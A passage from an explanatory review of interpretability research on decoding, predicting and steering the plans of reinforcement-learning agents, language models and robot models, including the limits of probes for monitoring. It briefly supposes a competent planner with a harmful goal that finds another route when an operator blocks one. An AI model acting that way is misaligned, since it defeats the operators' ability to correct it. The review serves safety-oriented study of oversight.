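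A Sokoban agent that blocks a corridor does have to continue from that position. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that a language model may likewise face more pressure to plan if it is trained by reinforcement learning on text it has generated. They offer this as a possible explanation for the limited planning they found, but did not test it.

Developers add reinforcement learning to many language models after the first stage of training. Sandmann and colleagues compare one form of it to Leela's training. In this form, a model writes many chains of reasoning, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful chains more likely. But that reasoning appears as readable text, while the studies of rhymes and articles look for plans that the model never writes down.

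The main Qwen-3 results come from versions with additional training to follow instructions. Hanna and Ameisen also tested versions without this training, which were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an" but much worse at choosing "is" when one animal remained. Next-token prediction is therefore enough for planning one word ahead in the first task. They attribute the difference in the second task to the material used in each training stage, because instruction training includes a lot of mathematics.

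## Can a decoded plan be used to predict or redirect an agent?

An operator could read a decoded plan to find out what the agent is about to do, or alter it to make the agent do something else. For instance, a warning that a self-driving car is about to run a red light would leave time to intervene. Most experiments on these uses involve different agents or methods from the Sokoban probe experiments, so they are mainly indirect evidence about what decoded maps could do.

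### Predicting the next five moves

*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compares four agents playing Sokoban. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly with a learned world model. The DRC agent has no such model but behaves as if it plans. Chung et al. class IMPALA, an actor-critic agent with a convolutional network, as an agent that doesn't plan.

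They trained a separate network, the predictor, on recorded play. One task was to predict the agent's next five actions, and the other was to predict whether it would step on a blue tile within five steps.

In the simplest version, the predictor receives the current board and the action the agent has just chosen. In the inner-state version, it also receives some of the agent's internal computation. For MuZero, it receives the imagined line of play that the search visited most often, and for Thinker, all the imagined lines. For the DRC agent, it receives the hidden states of the recurrent layers, and for IMPALA, the activations of the last convolutional layer.

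MuZero's plan made the predictor much more accurate. Thinker's imagined lines also helped considerably, and the DRC agent's hidden states helped moderately. Chung and colleagues describe the gain for IMPALA as minimal. Getting all five actions right is hard, since a predictor with 90% accuracy on each action and independent errors would do so only about 59% of the time. Some errors are unavoidable with MuZero because it searches again at every move and can drop a plan it made one move earlier.

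The explicit planners may have done better partly because their plans are easier to read. MuZero's plan is already a list of actions, the same form as the prediction. For the DRC agent, the predictor received hidden states and had to learn how they correspond to moves. Maps decoded with Bush and colleagues' probes would have supplied part of that correspondence, but the predictor did not receive them.

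On the blue-tile task, using the agents' inner states improved predictions for MuZero and Thinker but not for the DRC agent or IMPALA. Chung and colleagues suggest that the last two agents ignore the tile. The DRC result is still somewhat surprising, because Bush and colleagues could decode which squares their own DRC agent would step onto, and the predictor's input included which square was blue. However, the predictor would have had to learn to look up that one square and to work out whether the agent would reach it within five steps. A probe on the DRC agent's hidden state at the blue square could show whether the information was missing or only hard to extract.

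### Running a copy of the agent in a simulator

Another way to predict an agent's behavior is to place a copy of it in a simulated environment and see what it does. Chung and colleagues trained a world model for this purpose, let the DRC and IMPALA agents act in it, and gave the predictor the resulting sequences. This worked very well for these two agents, better than using inner states did for MuZero and Thinker.

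But a simulator's errors accumulate. Suppose each simulated step has a 5% chance of going wrong in a way that changes the agent's later moves. About 77% of five-step forecasts would avoid such an error, but only about 36% of twenty-step forecasts would. To test the effect of a worse model, the researchers made the world model smaller, added randomness to the environment, or hid part of its state. Prediction from inner states was generally more robust to these changes than simulation.

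The proposed explanation is that an explicit planner can adapt to flaws in its own model, so its plan still predicts its moves well. A DRC agent in a flawed simulator faces situations its training did not prepare it for. This explains why plans from MuZero and Thinker remain predictive, but it gives no reason to expect the same of a plan decoded from a DRC agent.

### When internal information adds something

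An agent's activations save an observer from repeating the agent's computation, which may require its weights and an accurate simulator. They also help when the observer has an incomplete record of the agent's observations. For instance, an observer who sees only the current board of a corridor level can't tell whether a DRC agent has already had time to plan. If the record is complete and the network is deterministic, the activations add nothing to it in principle, because the network computes them from the record and its weights.

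Simple observations of the environment can partly predict what an agent will do. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network trained to reach cheese that was always near the top-right corner of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner. A simple classifier using only three distances measured on the maze predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would. To show that looking inside the network is worthwhile, a forecast from its activations would have to beat the classifier, not just the constant guess.

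Internal information can also fail because the agent doesn't represent what the observer cares about. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) studies an agent in the platform game CoinRun that can ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. With methods that relied on its internal state, the agent asked for help only after making a mistake. Further tests suggested that this internal state didn't represent the coin.

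*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) combines prediction and steering in language models. It trains linear probes to estimate how likely a model is to behave in a certain way later in its answer, then steers the model using the features that carry this information. The probes predict the probability of a behaviour but not the sequence of steps leading to it.

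### Routes, goals and tendencies

Redirecting an agent can mean changing its goal, its route to that goal, or a general tendency in how it acts. A tendency, such as moving slowly, can affect the agent's behaviour whatever its goal is.

Bush and colleagues' Shortcut interventions changed the agent's route, and their Cutoff interventions made the agent clear a corridor, but in both cases it was still trying to get boxes onto targets. Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened kernels so that their network could solve a 40×40 level. This changed a tendency of the network, because it affected how far every route could extend.

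Success with one kind of change doesn't show that the others are possible. A Sokoban agent has only ever had one kind of goal, so it may have no separate representation of that goal to edit, even though its routes are easy to alter. Similarly, making a robot slow down on command doesn't change where it goes. The difference matters for safety because a competent planner with a harmful goal may find another way to reach it if an operator blocks only its route.

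### Moving the cheese inside the network

Mini and colleagues looked for the maze agent's goal in a layer about halfway through its 3.5-million-parameter network. The layer has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid. By inspecting them, the researchers found 11 whose activations track the position of the cheese.

They tested the channels at decision squares, where the path to the cheese separates from the path to the top-right corner. Across 200 mazes, they replaced the activations in the 11 channels with those from another maze. The agent's most likely move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly through the position of the cheese, but they also carry some other information that affects its moves.

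The simplest edit changed one of the layer's 32,768 activations. The researchers chose a position in one channel and set its activation to +5.5, as if the cheese were there. In many of their examples, the agent then went to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the real cheese, but in others the edit did not redirect it.

To measure this, they removed the cheese and scored how strongly the edited network favoured the shortest path to each possible target square:

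score = (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n)^(1/n)

Here p_1 to p_n are the probabilities that the network gives to the n moves on the path. On 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 after editing one channel and 0.695 after editing all 11. These scores are not success rates, since a score of 0.647 on a ten-step path means that the agent has only a 0.647^10, or about 1.3%, chance of following the path exactly. At 0.695, the chance is about 2.6%. The agent can still arrive after a pause or a wrong turn, so its chance of reaching the target is higher.

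Targets far from the path to the top-right corner were harder to reach. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more strongly than any edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

These experiments changed the agent's destination but may not have changed its goal. An agent that seeks cheese will go somewhere new if it represents the cheese as being there. Another intervention fits this interpretation. The researchers calculated a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, and in most of the examples it had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding it didn't make the agent seek cheese more.

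An edit would show a change of goal only if it made the agent prefer the corner while the agent still represented the cheese correctly. A second vector may come closer to this. Adding it drew the agent towards the top-right corner, although subtracting it didn't keep the agent away. But the researchers derived the vector by opening a path to a higher point in the maze, so it might also work by changing what the network represents about the walls.

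The mazes also make it hard to tell whether an edit gave the agent a new destination or a new route, because they have no loops and there is only one direct path between any two squares. A better test would use a maze with loops, where the experimenter could redirect the agent and then block its path. If the edit had set a new destination, the agent should find another way there.

It isn't clear that this agent plans. The straight-line distance to the cheese helps predict its choice even after accounting for the number of steps, whereas an ideal planner's choice would generally depend only on the number of steps. Redirecting the agent requires only a representation of where to go that later layers use, which need not be part of a plan.

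### Steering robots

Vision-language-action models are much larger networks that learn to control robots by imitating expert demonstrations. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) steered two of them using the vocabulary that the models retain from their earlier training on images and text.

Each layer of such a model contains a feedforward part, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

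output = a_1w_1 + a_2w_2 + … + a_mw_m

The activations a_i depend on the input, but the vectors w_i don't. Häon and colleagues found which words each vector makes more likely and grouped vectors with related words, such as words about slowness. To steer the model, they set the activations for one group to a constant α and left the rest unchanged.

The simulation tests used OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter model, on ten long tasks. The robot's hand moved 27.73% further on average with "fast" groups than with "slow" ones. Depending on the settings, the effect ranged from about zero to 1.4 standard deviations. Groups related to "up" had little effect in the early layers alone and much more in the late layers.

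On a physical robot arm, the researchers used π0-FAST, a three-billion-parameter model, after training it further on their own demonstrations, which varied in height or speed but weren't labeled for either. Steering with the "low" group produced the lowest movements and steering with the "slow" group the slowest, and both had more effect than adding a descriptive word to the instruction. The "high" and "fast" groups gave results similar to no intervention. In the speed test, the robot carried out only the unsteered model's actions, and the researchers computed what the steered versions would have done, so the test doesn't show that the robot could finish its task while moving slowly.

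This method changes a robot's tendency rather than editing its plan. It adds the same influence at every step, without referring to any future position or action, and doesn't require decoding what the robot intends to do. It also finds features through words, so it needs no labels from completed episodes. But words describe behaviour only roughly, and Häon and colleagues warn that one group of features may combine "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

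Later studies have tried to steer robots without disrupting their tasks. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds linearly readable information about the robot's state and actions, and uses it for steering in simulation and on hardware. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaces a constant steering strength with a controller trained by reinforcement learning to adjust the strength over time, balancing the desired tendency against completing the task.

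The best evidence for changing a robot's goal comes from *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026). The researchers told a robot to put one object in a basket, then edited the features at the word naming that object so that they represented a different one. They found these features with a variant of the sparse autoencoder in which each feature is a small group of numbers. The robot chose the substituted object in all 60 trials, which covered three pairs of objects, and put it in the basket in 93.3% of them. With features from an ordinary sparse autoencoder, it chose the substituted object in 88.3% of trials and completed the task in 75.0%.

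The objects and the basket were in new positions in every trial, so the edit couldn't have worked by imposing one fixed route. However, it changed the model's representation of a word in its instructions, which is close to giving the robot a different instruction. The experiment doesn't show that the same method could change a goal that no instruction had specified.

The researchers also redirected the robot's reach by editing its internal representation of where objects are in the image, or of the position it is aiming for. Editing a single feature for the target position reproduced 99.7% of the shift they got by copying activations from a run with the other object as the target. This edit is the most like changing a planned movement, but they tested it only on the first group of actions the model predicted, not over a whole task. They note that such edits would have to be updated as the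 robot moves, because the image and the robot's position change.

### Obstacles to practical use

The Sokoban method needs many completed episodes, because the labels record what the agent eventually did. Bush and colleagues could generate 3,000 training episodes quickly in a simulator. If a robot task took 12 seconds, 3,000 episodes would take ten hours, plus the time needed to reset the objects. The experimenter would also have to collect new labels after any further training.

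Rare behaviour is a bigger problem. If an agent did something dangerous in one episode out of 10,000, there would be a 74% chance that 3,000 episodes contained no example of it. A probe that has learned concepts such as "the agent will step here" from ordinary play might still detect the early signs of a dangerous route, but the operator would have to trust the probe in situations unlike those in its training data.

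Small errors also add up over a whole map. The best 1×1 probe for box pushes is right on about 99% of squares. If its errors were independent, it would get all 64 squares right only about 53% of the time. The errors probably cluster on difficult boards, so more maps may be entirely correct, but the others would then contain several errors each.

Plans also change during an episode, so it is hard to decide when to act on one. In the corridor levels, the first decoded plan often contains a mistake that the network corrects given more time. An alarm based on that plan would be correct if the agent moved at once, but false if it stood still and fixed the mistake. Waiting for the plan to settle reduces false alarms, but the agent may make an irreversible push first. An operator could intervene only after the prediction stays the same for several ticks, and use recorded episodes to measure how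 many mistakes this catches in time.

The most detailed evidence comes from networks with a few million parameters or fewer, playing games in which the whole board is visible, so the experimenter knows every square that a plan could refer to. A robot's plan may depend on objects it hasn't seen yet, and a correct forecast can become wrong when one of them comes into view. In robot experiments on models with billions of parameters, researchers have edited tendencies, target objects and the start of a movement, but they haven't decoded a complete plan.
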